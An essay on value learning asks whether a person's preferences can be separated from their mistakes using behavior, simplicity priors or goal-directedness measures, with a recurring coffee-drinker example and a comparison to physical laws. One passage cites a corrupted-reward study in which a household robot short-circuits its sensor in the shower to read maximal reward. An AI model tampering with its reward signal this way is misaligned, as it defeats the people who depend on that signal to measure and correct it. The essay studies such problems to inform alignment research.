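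The philosopher John Earman thinks Laudan and Leplin dismiss the problem too quickly. He argues that how serious it is depends on how scientists draw conclusions from evidence, and Laudan and Leplin don't specify a method. Earman considers Bayesian methods the most promising, but he shows that even with these, theories about unobservable things raise worries that predictions about things not yet observed do not. He also gives uncontrived examples of the problem. General relativity, for instance, allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart.

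The coffee drinker's case might be like Lorentz's. Suppose psychologists find that tired people make more errors in arithmetic, misplace their keys and send emails they later regret. These findings would support a general theory that tiredness impairs judgment, which in turn would support pair (d), on which the drinker chooses wrongly when tired. The odds between (d) and (a) stay fixed only when both accounts predict the evidence equally well, so evidence from elsewhere could change them.

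However, the psychologists counted a wrong sum as an error only because they assumed the person wanted the right answer. A rival theory holds that tired people do exactly what they want, but care less about sums or even want to get them wrong. To compare the two theories fairly, we have to include the sums and the emails in the behavior we are explaining, and Theorem 1 produces rivals for this larger policy too. Some philosophers make the same reply to Laudan and Leplin about physics. If outside evidence favors one theory, they look for equivalent rivals among larger bodies of belief that include that evidence. They may not find any in physics, but Theorem 1 guarantees them for behavior. Indirect support can therefore favor (d) only if it comes from something other than behavior or relies on a normative assumption, such as that people usually want correct answers.

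### Believing only the predictions

Van Fraassen drew another lesson from Newton's absolute space. In his view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. A physicist can accept Newton's mechanics as empirically adequate and have no opinion about absolute velocity. Critics ask why a cautious person should believe even this much, since a theory that has fitted every observation so far could fail tomorrow. Van Fraassen answers that we should believe as much as we need to take full advantage of our theories, and no more. Trusting a theory's predictions is also risky, but we can't use the theory without doing so.

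Someone who follows this advice would believe only that the coffee drinker drinks coffee when tired and declines it when rested. That is enough for a café owner deciding how much coffee to make, but not for a friend wondering whether to hide the coffee on tired mornings, because the friend's decision depends on whether the drinker would be better off without it. By van Fraassen's own standard, the friend needs to believe more than the café owner does, but can't work out what to believe from the drinker's behavior.

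### Waiting for a serious rival

Most philosophers of science are less cautious than van Fraassen and see no reason to give up a good theory just because an equivalent rival might exist. Philip Kitcher, for instance, wants to see the rival before judging whether it is "sufficiently serious to threaten our confidence".

Some philosophers have tried to meet this demand with recipes that produce a rival for any theory. André Kukla's recipe is to assert that all of a theory's predictions are true but the theory itself is false. In another, powerful beings manipulate our experience so that the theory only seems true. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that such rivals are versions of Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens every belief equally and so raises no special problem for science.

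Norton adds that rivals of this kind borrow from the theory they reject. Suppose someone claims that God created the world in 4004 BC, with all its fossils already in place. To know which fossils to expect, they have to consult ordinary geology, and nothing in the fossils points to 4004 BC instead of 8008 BC or last Tuesday. Tulodziecki similarly argues in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that, with enough effort, one can make the theory that NASA faked the moon landing fit the evidence, but that this isn't enough to make it a serious rival.

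Pair (b), on which the coffee drinker always does the opposite of what they want, seems no more serious than the claim that the moon landing was faked. Pair (c), on which the drinker acts purely on reflex, seems little better. But (c) needs only the list of what the drinker does, so it doesn't depend on (d) the way the creation story depends on geology.

Kitcher's advice would be good if these were the only rivals, but there are others. Pair (a), on which the drinker wants coffee when tired and not when rested, is close to what economists usually assume about people. On another account, the drinker likes coffee in both states but mistakenly resists it when rested, and most people know someone like that. Tulodziecki argues that the contenders in real scientific disputes all tend to have virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power, so those virtues often fail to settle the disputes. The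 same seems true of these accounts.

The two cases also differ in how much we get wrong if we pick the wrong theory. Stanford remarks that if we believe Newton's mechanics with the wrong absolute velocity, most of what we believe is still true. But if we believe (d) and the drinker actually likes coffee in both states, we are wrong every morning about what the drinker wants.

### What an assistant would do about the coffee

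A physicist could work with either general relativity or the theory that invisible angels push particles around, but doesn't have to consider them equally probable. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that angels could push particles in many ways and only one imitates general relativity, so anyone who considers that version as probable as general relativity has picked it using knowledge of how the particles moved.

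The choice of account for the coffee drinker matters as soon as an assistant acts on it. Suppose the assistant decides each morning whether the drinker has coffee by maximizing the reward function from one of the four pairs.

| Account of the drinker | Tired morning | Rested morning |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Always does what they want | Serves coffee | Withholds coffee |
| (b) Always does the opposite of what they want | Withholds coffee | Serves coffee |
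| (c) Acts on reflex and wants nothing | Either | Either |
| (d) Wants no coffee, but errs when tired | Withholds coffee | Withholds coffee |

On the further account, the drinker wants coffee in both states, so the assistant serves it every morning. Every possible plan therefore follows from at least one of the accounts, though they all predict the same behavior from a drinker who is left alone.

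The assistant's regret shows what relying on the wrong account would cost. In symbols,

regret(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve.

Over one tired morning and one rested one, the best plan earns 2 if (d) is correct. An assistant that relies on (a) serves coffee on the tired morning and earns 1, so its regret is 1. If (a) is correct and the assistant relies on (b), it earns 0 instead of 2, the worst possible result.

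An assistant that looks for a cautious policy instead runs into the bound of half the maximum regret, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved for machines that receive faulty information about reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot could decide that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the cake reading is the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behavior as a similarly faulty signal of what the person wants. If the reward function could be anything, then for every policy π

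max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a person gets a reward of 1 for each morning with coffee and −1 for each morning without, and the assistant serves coffee on seven mornings out of ten. Its total reward is 7 − 3 = 4 out of a possible 10, so its regret is 6. Under the opposite reward function, the same policy gets −4 out of a possible 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 however often the assistant serves coffee, so at least one of them is 10 or more. The worst possible regret is 20, which comes from never serving coffee to someone who loves it or always serving it to someone who hates it. In general, if the total reward under R can range from m to M and a policy gets V, its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half of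 M − m.

The assistant can be in this position with only two candidate reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which is rewarded, and a machine that can't determine which. No strategy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable reward either way.

These results concern the worst case, which may be unlikely. An assistant that is 90 percent sure a person likes coffee can serve it with an expected regret of only 0.2 per morning, a 10 percent chance of losing 2. But if its 90 percent comes from a mistaken assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want, watching the person won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the observed reward relates to the true one, and then show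 that machines can do better if, for instance, some readings are known to be reliable.

### Are the stakes a matter of evidence?

A comment on Armstrong's essay points out a weakness in the comparison with angels. Someone who cares about angels might act differently if they believed in them. A person who thought that pushing heavy objects hurts angels might refuse to build trains, though the trains would run the same way under either theory. Such a person would even pay to stop others from changing their mind, although the change wouldn't affect any of their predictions.

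Less fanciful goals can have the same effect. Norton mentions the old worry that a scientist is keeping our brains in vats and feeding them perfectly realistic experiences. Parents who save for a child's education care whether the child really exists, and no experience could settle the question. They save anyway, because they consider the vat very improbable. So even outside the study of values, differences between theories that no observation can separate can matter a great deal to what we should do, and people manage by relying on what they found probable to begin with.

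This is a good reply to the claim that high stakes make the evidence about values worse. Evidence fails to separate the accounts of the coffee drinker just as it fails to separate general relativity from the angels. The stakes depend on what we are trying to do. An engineer wants a bridge to stay up, and equivalent theories make the same prediction about whether it will. An assistant that is supposed to give people what they want has a goal that refers to the reward function, which is what the equivalent accounts differ on. Engineers can act because they don't need to choose between their theories, and parents can because one of their two theories is so hard to believe. The assistant has neither advantage when two credible accounts of the coffee drinker imply different actions. Frost-Arnold and Magnus say that scientists who can't responsibly choose between two theories, and whose actions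 depend on the difference, must "muddle along" in their uncertainty.

The assistant could avoid the choice if it had a different goal. A machine that only has to imitate the coffee drinker needs to know only the policy. It would have coffee on tired mornings and decline it on rested ones. An assistant relying on (a) would arrange the same thing, but imitation doesn't require anyone to claim that the drinker never makes mistakes. If (d) is correct, the imitator repeats the drinker's mistake every tired morning. Complete knowledge of the policy would largely remove one reason for learning a reward function instead, because the policy already covers what the person would do in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong and Mindermann mention another reason, that a machine may have to be easy to interpret. A machine meant to do better than people also needs more than the policy, because it can't improve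 on someone's choices, by that person's own standards, without an account of which choices were mistakes.

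## Can simplicity pick out the intended explanation?

Behavior alone can't show which of the drinker's choices were mistakes, but a simplicity prior might. It favors the pair with the shortest program among those that yield the drinker's policy. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that this will not be the intended pair.

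### Building degenerate pairs from any pair

Suppose we have a program for some pair (p, R) that yields the coffee drinker's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations to alter such a pair. We can set every reward to zero, or replace R with a function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. We can replace p with the greedy planner, or with a planner that returns the policy whatever the rewards are. We can also negate R or p. The negated planner −p reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

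Two to four of these operations produce each of the degenerate pairs from the coffee example.

| Result | What to do to (p, R) |
|---|---|
| (a) Always does what they want | Reward whatever the policy does, then make the planner greedy |
| (b) Always does the opposite of what they want | Do the same as for (a), then negate both the planner and the rewards |
| (c) Acts on reflex and wants nothing | Make the planner return the policy regardless, then set all rewards to zero |

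None of this takes much code. In Armstrong and Mindermann's draft, the greedy planner takes a single line, and the reward function for (a) is a short test of whether an action matches the policy. They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if applying a short series of these operations, such as any in the table, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits.

Proposition 7 follows from applying one of the recipes to the shortest pair that yields the policy. The resulting degenerate pair yields the policy too, so it can't be shorter than the original, and it is at most c bits longer. Each of (a), (b) and (c) is therefore within c bits of the minimum. This holds for any policy, however complicated, because the recipes reuse whatever program already produces it.

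### Reversing the signs

Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair more directly. It states that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. Inserting two minus signs turns either pair into the other.

In the coffee example, negating both the rewards and the planner leaves the behavior the same. In pair (d), declining is worth 1 and drinking 0 in both states. The planner picks the best action when the person is rested and the worst when they are tired, so they decline when rested and drink when tired. Negating the rewards makes declining worth −1 and leaves drinking at 0. The negated planner picks the worst action when the person is rested, so they still decline, and the best when they are tired, so they still drink.

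Adding 1 to every reward changes no choice, but makes drinking worth 1 and declining worth 0. This is the account on which the drinker likes coffee in both states and wrongly resists it when rested. So the mirror image of the intended pair is a plausible rival, unlike (b), which is contrived.

The two minus signs may add very little complexity. Engineers often describe a task as minimizing a loss where others would say maximizing a reward, and neither description is noticeably longer. In the draft's code, the only difference between the greedy planner and its opposite is that one uses "argmax" (find the action with the highest value) and the other uses "argmin" (find the action with the lowest).

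### The case that the intended pair is longer

Neither proposition establishes how long the intended pair is. It could be the shortest pair or far longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for a real person its length is well above the minimum (Conjecture 9). They argue for this but do not prove it.

Their main argument uses what we can call a *bias function*. For each state s it gives

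B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a),

the reward of what the person does minus the highest immediate reward on offer. For pairs (a) and (c) it is 0 in every state, and for (b) it is −1 in every state. For (d) it is −1 when the drinker is tired and 0 when they are rested. A fair account of a real person would have a far more complicated bias function. It would count paying more because of an irrelevant number as a mistake, and paying more for chocolate that tastes better as no mistake at all. It would also register every sensible sacrifice, such as saving money, because B looks only at immediate reward.

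A program for the intended pair can be used to compute both the policy and the bias function, so it must be about as long as the shortest program that produces both. If the bias function is complicated even given the policy, producing both takes many more bits than producing the policy alone. The degenerate pairs take barely more bits than the policy alone, so the intended pair needs a longer program than they do.

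The draft turns this into a theorem with an explicit premise. Let C be an upper bound, in bits, on the complexity of each simple operation. If producing the policy and the bias function together takes over 5C bits more than producing the policy alone, then the intended pair is longer than all three degenerate pairs. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called this premise strong and unjustified, suspected that the 5 was there to make the proof work, and pointed out that C itself could be large. The reviewer found the premise convincing after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation.

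The coffee drinker example can't settle the question, because in pair (d) the drinker makes a mistake exactly when they drink coffee. The bias function therefore follows from the policy in one short step, and the premise fails. Conjecture 9 is about people whose mistakes don't correspond so simply to what they do.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that Propositions 7 and 8 are compatible with what he named the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which says that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. On this hypothesis, the best program for predicting the coffee drinker would represent what the drinker wants and how they go wrong. A degenerate pair needs a program for the policy, and the shortest such program would contain the intended pair. Each degenerate pair would then be the intended pair plus a wrapper, and so slightly longer.

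Kokotajlo thinks the arguments for Conjecture 9 show only that the intended pair is complex, which nobody doubts. A human brain produces human behavior, so every program for that behavior will be long. For the conjecture to hold, the intended pair must be longer than that behavior requires. He similarly thinks that the long failure of philosophers and economists to separate people's values from their biases shows only that the task is hard, and that physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either.

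He also denies that something must be longer if it contains more information. The phrase "20 digits of 9" is shorter than the number written out, even though it contains information the number lacks, such as how to spell "digits". Similarly, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain facts about that person's biases.

Armstrong replied by comparing two files, both compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second one that is large and complicated. Unless the second picture follows from the first, the second file must be bigger. The shared picture stands for the policy and the extra one for the bias function. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because if his hypothesis is true, the extra picture does follow from the shared one and the files are about the same size. Armstrong accepted that this was possible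 but said it needed support. He added that nobody had found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, which counted against there being one.

A footnote of Armstrong's shows what such a way would involve. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000,000 bits long, the shortest for the policy and the biases together is 1,000,003, and only eight programs of up to 1,000,003 bits produce the policy. Then someone who knows the policy needs only log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to say which of the eight also contains the biases. With n such programs, they would need log₂ n bits. If the program for the intended pair is close to the minimum length and few other programs that short produce the policy, the policy nearly implies the pair's biases.

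This helps Kokotajlo more than it helps Armstrong. In the example, the way to get from the policy to the biases is easy to describe: run every program of up to 1,000,003 bits, collect the eight that produce the policy, and pick the right one. No one could carry this out, so it is weak evidence that nobody has found the biases that way. An encrypted file likewise looks random to anyone without the key, even if the key is short.

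A commenter made a different case for the conjecture. If N pairs are about as complex as the intended one, the intended one has roughly a 1 in N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that the pairs aren't equally likely to be the shortest, because many of the rivals are the intended pair with an odd twist added and so must be longer. This is right about rivals built that way, but it doesn't cover programs that produce the behavior without representing wants at all. The commenter would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that drove what they do.

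Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis either. He expects that a mature science of the brain will describe many parts that don't divide into a planner and a reward. He claims that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't refuted it, and he is correct. He also gives a case in which people seem to judge motives by simplicity. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, only when others are watching, and to charities that achieve nothing. We could explain each lapse separately, or conclude that the person wants to look generous. Most people would prefer the second explanation because it is simpler. But it is simpler only if we assume the person is fairly good at getting what they want, because "wants to look selfish and always fails" is nearly as short.

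### What the hypothesis would achieve

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose c is 10 bits and the shortest pair that yields a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits.

| Length in bits | If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true | If Conjecture 9 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Intended pair with both signs reversed | At most 1,000,010 | 1,049,990 to 1,050,010 |
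| Degenerate pairs (a), (b) and (c) | At most 1,000,010 | At most 1,000,010 |

In the right-hand column, a simplicity prior makes each degenerate pair at least 2⁴⁹⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as the intended pair, so the search is hopeless. In the left-hand column, the intended pair is the most probable. But each extra bit halves a pair's weight, so the intended pair is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as each degenerate pair or its own mirror image. In general, the factor is at most 2ᶜ.

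Data never raise the probability of the intended explanation relative to rivals that predict the same behavior. In prediction, by contrast, a wrong theory with a 10-bit lead loses it after ten observations if it does 1 bit worse on each.

A lead of 1,024 to 1 would still be useful, and if c were 30 the lead could reach a billion to 1. So on the hypothesis, simplicity might leave an observer almost certain of the intended pair. But c is only an upper limit on how many bits longer a rival is. If reversing the signs takes a single extra bit, the odds against the mirror image are 2 to 1, and the assistant has one chance in three of giving people the opposite of what they want (ignoring all other rivals). The weights of rivals also add up, so a thousand pairs that are each 10 bits longer than the intended one together have almost as much weight as it does.

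### Who chooses the language?

These small differences in length also depend on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount. People often dismiss the dependence for this reason, but Sterkenburg warns that the fixed amount is "not innocuous". The difference per symbol shrinks toward zero if we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, but for any particular object we can choose two languages that make its complexities differ by as much as we like.

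The pairs are particular objects of this kind. They don't grow as observations come in, so the effect of the language doesn't shrink. One language might have a short built-in command for maximizing and a slightly longer one for minimizing, and another might have the reverse. If these commands accounted for the entire difference in length between the intended pair and its mirror image, switching between the languages would change which pair was simpler, and therefore whether the observer concluded that the person likes coffee.

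Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is exceptionally short. Armstrong suggests in his exchange with Kokotajlo that people already have something like one. People have a *theory of mind*, an ability to judge what others want and where they make mistakes, and anyone who has it finds the intended account simple. Writing that ability as code is much harder than using it, just as walking comes easily to people but is harder to program into a robot than chess. Putting a theory of mind into the language would let the simplicity prior pick out the intended pair, but it would also be a very large normative assumption.

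Armstrong notes that two bits of information would rule out all the standard degenerate pairs, but other pairs that are almost as degenerate would take their place. He expects that by the time we had excluded all of those, we would have specified the intended pair by hand. In the draft, simplicity has the more modest role of helping us extend an assumption to new cases. Once we have assumed that shame is a sign of having fallen short of a goal, it is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean much the same thing than to give each one its own meaning.

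### Counting running time

A short program can take a very long time to run. Kokotajlo imagines one that simulates an entire universe with simple laws until its inhabitants write out a particular person's policy, which the program then copies. That could be the shortest program for the policy, though no one would accept it as an explanation of the person. A *speed prior* penalizes programs for running time as well as length. Kokotajlo thinks something like it suits finite minds better, since a brain has limited time to make a decision.

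In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so a 1,000-bit program that takes about a million steps scores about 1,020. The other adds the running time itself, which gives the same program a score of about 1,001,000.

Pair (c) does well under both versions. Its planner never looks at the rewards, so running it takes hardly any longer than running the policy. Pair (a) takes longer with an ordinary greedy planner, which has to find the reward for every available action and run the policy each time to see whether the action matches. With eight actions, this takes eight times as long, which adds 3 to the score under the logarithmic version and millions of steps under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting planners read the code of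 the reward function. The planner checks whether the code has the form "1 if this matches the policy, otherwise 0". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the result. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary greedy planner.

Kokotajlo replies that the intended pair could still be the best one by this measure. That is possible, but pair (c) would score almost as well, and so would the mirror image, because reversing a sign takes almost no time.

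Other measures have similar problems. Penalizing only the reward function's complexity favors (c), whose rewards are all zero. Penalizing only the planner's favors (a), whose planner is one line long. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but we could still describe the drinker as acting purely on reflex on weekdays and optimizing perfectly on weekends. This description spreads the complexity over both parts and is no closer to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most people who suggested such rules to them wanted to escape the theorem and had no independent reason for the rule.

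### Scoring a goal by success as well

Later proposals require the goal to be simple and also test how well the behavior achieves it. The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes looking for "the simplest computable utility function that the behavior is already optimizing" (a utility function scores outcomes or histories, much as a reward function scores actions). Without some further condition, a function that gives everything the same score would qualify, because all behavior is optimal for it.

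Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed several ways to include success. One gives each candidate utility function U a probability proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well under U as the observed one),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A goal scores well if it is short and if few random policies would achieve it as fully.

We can try this on a coffee drinker who faces 100 kinds of morning, is tired on 20 of them, and has coffee on exactly those 20. Under a random policy, a fair coin toss determines whether the drinker has coffee on each kind of morning. The goal lengths are invented, and the last column is the gain from success minus the goal's length.

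| Candidate goal | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Gain from success in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never have coffee | 10 | About 1 in 1.8 billion | 31 | 21 |
| Always have coffee | 10 | Almost certain | 0 | −10 |
| Have coffee when tired and not otherwise | 20 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 80 |

The method separates the intended goal from its opposite by 31 bits, or about 2 billion to 1, compared with at most 2ᶜ to 1 for a simplicity prior over pairs. But the third goal, under which the drinker never makes a mistake, scores highest. Because the drinker's lapses follow a pattern, adding the pattern to the goal takes 10 bits and gains 69. A commenter raised a similar worry that if a lifetime contains more actions than a description of the person's brain has bits, the best-scoring goal may be to act exactly as that brain does. This assumes that random policies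 are drawn evenly from all possible ones, and another choice would give different answers.

Kosoy's measure of *goal-directed intelligence* is designed to block this. It is the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the observed behavior, minus the length of the goal's description. The full definition also subtracts the length of a description of the agent's beliefs. If the goal is to copy the behavior exactly, the program and the goal are about equally long, so the measure is close to zero. For a strong chess player whose goal is to win, matching the player might take 900,000 bits and describing the goal 1,000, so the measure would be 899,000. If the goal is to lose, a very short program that throws away its pieces does better than the player, so the measure is negative. The coffee drinker scores about zero for every goal in the table, since a short program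 is enough to produce either choice, having coffee or refusing it.

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and thinks behavior alone can reveal an agent's goals. She conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in her sense. She later said her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, but hoped another version would hold. Even if one does, the chess player's moves are compatible with wanting to lose and being very bad at losing. Her measure excludes that explanation because it counts behavior as a sign of a goal only when the behavior achieves the goal. This is a normative assumption, though a much smaller one than a whole theory of mind. Few people would reject it for chess players, but it is less safe for someone trying to break a habit.

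*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a related working system based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. The system watches a triangle move around a grid containing four colored balloons. It starts with even odds that the triangle is an "agent" heading for one of the balloons or a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored "device" by over 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored "agent" by about 940 to 1. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when it could have taken 36, and the odds still favored "agent" by almost 100,000 to 1, so the method can recognize a goal that something pursues imperfectly.

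It can do so because the observer already knows what kind of planner to expect. An agent in this system takes one of the best actions with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The list of goals is also fixed, and does not include staying away from a balloon. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which describes this work as the most closely related to its own, distinguishes which goal a system is optimizing from how far it can be seen as optimizing any goal. Orseau and colleagues mainly address whether something is an agent at all. Even on that question, they note that under a pure simplicity prior, describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of an interpreter that works out what agents do. That limit plays the same part as c in Proposition 7, where the reflex account (c) is never much more complex than its rivals.

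With only two actions, their formula doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose the coffee drinker has coffee on 21 mornings out of 30. That makes 9 errors if the drinker wants coffee and 21 if the drinker wants to avoid it. The observer starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable, so both goals get the same probability. To break the tie, the observer has to assume that people choose correctly more often than not. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which models an agent as trying to make some goal event as probable as possible, calls its own model of rationality "normative".

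## Does physics face the same problem with laws and initial conditions?

Kokotajlo also objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with *initial conditions*, the state in which things start. Kokotajlo writes this as L(C) = E, where C stands for the initial conditions, L for the laws and E for everything that ever happens. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and degenerate answers fit it just as easily. If we can't use simplicity to identify a person's planner and reward function, he argued, we can't use it to identify the laws of physics either. He expected few philosophers of science to accept that conclusion on these grounds.

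### Four descriptions of one particle

Imagine a universe that lasts four seconds and contains one particle. The particle starts at position 0 and moves to 2, 4, 6 and 8 at one-second intervals. The table shows four ways to divide this history into conditions and laws.

| Split | Initial conditions | Laws | Final position if the particle had started at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Position 0, speed 2 | Each second, add the speed to the position | 12 |
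| Empty conditions | None | The positions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 |
| Idle laws | The positions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Whatever is on the list happens | 8 |
| Reversed signs | Position 0, reversed speed −2 | Each second, subtract the reversed speed from the position | 12 |

The split with empty conditions and the split with idle laws follow Kokotajlo's examples. With empty conditions, the laws give the same result however the particle starts. With idle laws, starting at speed 3 changes only the second entry on the list, from 2 to 3.

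Kokotajlo is right that physics has degenerate splits almost as simple as the intended one. Two commenters on Kokotajlo's post argued that simplicity rules out the lists, because a list of everything that happens in our universe would be unimaginably long. But a program doesn't have to store the list. It can compute the history from the intended laws and conditions and then present the result as a law. This adds only a few bits, as with the degenerate pairs in Proposition 7.

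He drew a similar conclusion from the reversed signs. If simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward function from their negatives, it can't distinguish any theory from a copy with two changes that cancel, and Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so values must be different, but that doesn't explain how they differ. In the example, the intended split and its reversed copy both put the faster particle at 12, so the reversal affects only how physicists write speeds down, whereas reversing a reward function affects what an assistant should do for the person. Simplicity barely separates the two versions in either case, but this is a problem only when the question is about values.

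### Is prediction enough?

One commenter argued that the split doesn't matter in physics. From L(C) = E we want the events E, so any split that yields the right events will do, whereas from p(R) = π we want R. Another thought that physicists already tolerate degenerate descriptions. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, and the predictions are the same whether we say that each outcome is random, that it follows a rule we can't see, or that it was on a list fixed before the universe began. The commenter accepted this in physics but not for people's preferences.

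Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. His example was whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if we had posted the launch codes on the internet. We usually answer such a *counterfactual* question by changing the initial conditions, keeping the laws and working out the new history. But if the conditions are empty and the laws list whatever happened, the same events follow whatever we change, so we would conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless.

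Counterfactual questions like this are part of ordinary physics. The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Humean Reductionism About Laws Of Nature*, considers why the planets' orbits aren't perfect ellipses. They aren't because the planets pull on one another, and part of what this means is that a planet alone with the sun would follow a nearly perfect ellipse. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, while Newton's also let us work out how they would have moved under other conditions. Hall counts this as an advantage separate from their greater accuracy. Kokotajlo therefore has a good answer to the claim that physicists need only predictions. One of his critics even agreed that we probably couldn't use simplicity and accuracy alone to find laws that answer counterfactual questions.

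Another commenter suggested answering them without any split. Solomonoff's predictor can continue any sequence, so we could give it everything observed so far, add a video of someone posting the launch codes, and have it predict what comes next.

This would work for some questions, but the predictor may answer a different question from the one we meant. Anyone who saw launch codes online would suspect they were fake or out of date, so a good predictor might forecast that nothing happens, even if posting the genuine codes would have led to a launch. Similarly, seeing people with umbrellas is a reason to expect rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. To learn what an action causes, the predictor needs examples in which people took that action for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a coin toss, so sequence prediction can replace the split only if the data already contain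 something like experiments.

### Trying a law on something new

A commenter pointed out that science normally answers "what if" questions with experiments. Another participant objected that an experiment, once done, is just one more thing that happened. That is true, but experiments still help because they let physicists check what a law implies about situations that had never occurred before.

Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argue that physicists learn most of what they know by creating new circumstances and seeing what happens. They give the example of Hans Christian Ørsted. Before 1820, experimenters had placed a compass needle at right angles to a wire, run a current through the wire and seen no effect. Ørsted placed the needle parallel to the wire, and it turned until it was at right angles to the wire. When a theory already predicts the result, as with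 the Higgs boson, the experiment turns a claim about what would happen into a claim about what does happen.

One reply to Kokotajlo is that the history of the universe contains many examples of what the laws of physics do with different inputs, because the laws turn earlier events into later ones. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but we see only one policy and never see the reward function.

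Suppose the universe contains a second particle, which starts at position 0 with speed 3. After four seconds it is at 12 and the first particle is at 8. A law that ignores how particles start would put both in the same place, so it must be wrong about at least one. The planner in pair (c), under which the coffee drinker acts on reflex, also ignores its input. But we can't show that it is wrong by giving it a different input, because the drinker has only one reward function. We also can't measure that reward function, as we can a particle's speed, unless we find or create a case in which we already know what the drinker wants.

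Kokotajlo could respond by treating the whole universe as one system with one starting state. The law would then list what both particles do, and no experiment could refute it, because the list would include the results of every experiment. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2022), describes such a law, which allows only the actual history of space and time, in every detail. It fits all the evidence we will ever have, just as general relativity does if it is true.

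So experiments don't rule out degenerate splits unless physicists also assume that one law applies to many separate systems. But physicists test that assumption whenever they try the law on a new system, and it has passed a great many tests. Nothing the coffee drinker does tests in the same way our assumption that the drinker chooses wrongly when tired but not when rested. The difference in inputs is therefore a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

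### What would unlimited data leave open?

Armstrong's main reply was that physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could solve their problem completely, but someone trying to work out a person's values would still have to choose. Whether he is right depends on what the unlimited data include.

Hall imagines a perfect physicist who knows the position, mass and charge of every particle at every time. In a universe that looked Newtonian throughout, she would be almost certain that Newton's laws were correct, but she would give a tiny probability to other laws that produced the same motions. She would be less certain in a universe containing just one particle that moves forever at constant velocity. Its laws could be Newton's, or its only law could be that all particles move at constant velocity. Both possibilities fit everything that happens in that universe and differ only in what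 two particles would do if they met, so she could not tell which was correct even with complete knowledge of the actual history.

This seems to support Kokotajlo, who imagined a physicist who already knows everything that will happen and still wants laws and initial conditions in order to answer counterfactual questions. But Armstrong's unlimited data also covered counterfactual worlds. That makes the comparison fair, because the theorem also gives the observer of values a policy that covers situations that never arise.

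With equally generous data, the physicist would know what would happen from every possible starting state. A rule that gives the outcome for every starting state is already a law of motion. These data rule out Kokotajlo's list, on which the same events happen however the universe starts. The physicist might still wonder how best to write the law down, but she could answer any question about what would happen. In contrast, someone who knows a person's whole policy still can't tell which of the person's actions are mistakes.

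Kokotajlo's analogy therefore wrongly matches a person's policy with the actual history of the universe. A policy is a rule, like a law, and the counterpart of the history is the list of things the person actually does. Inferring the policy from that list is ordinary induction, like inferring a law from the history. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step, and a physicist who wants to know what would happen doesn't need a similar one. This is the most important difference between the two problems, and it holds whether or not the laws of physics are simple.

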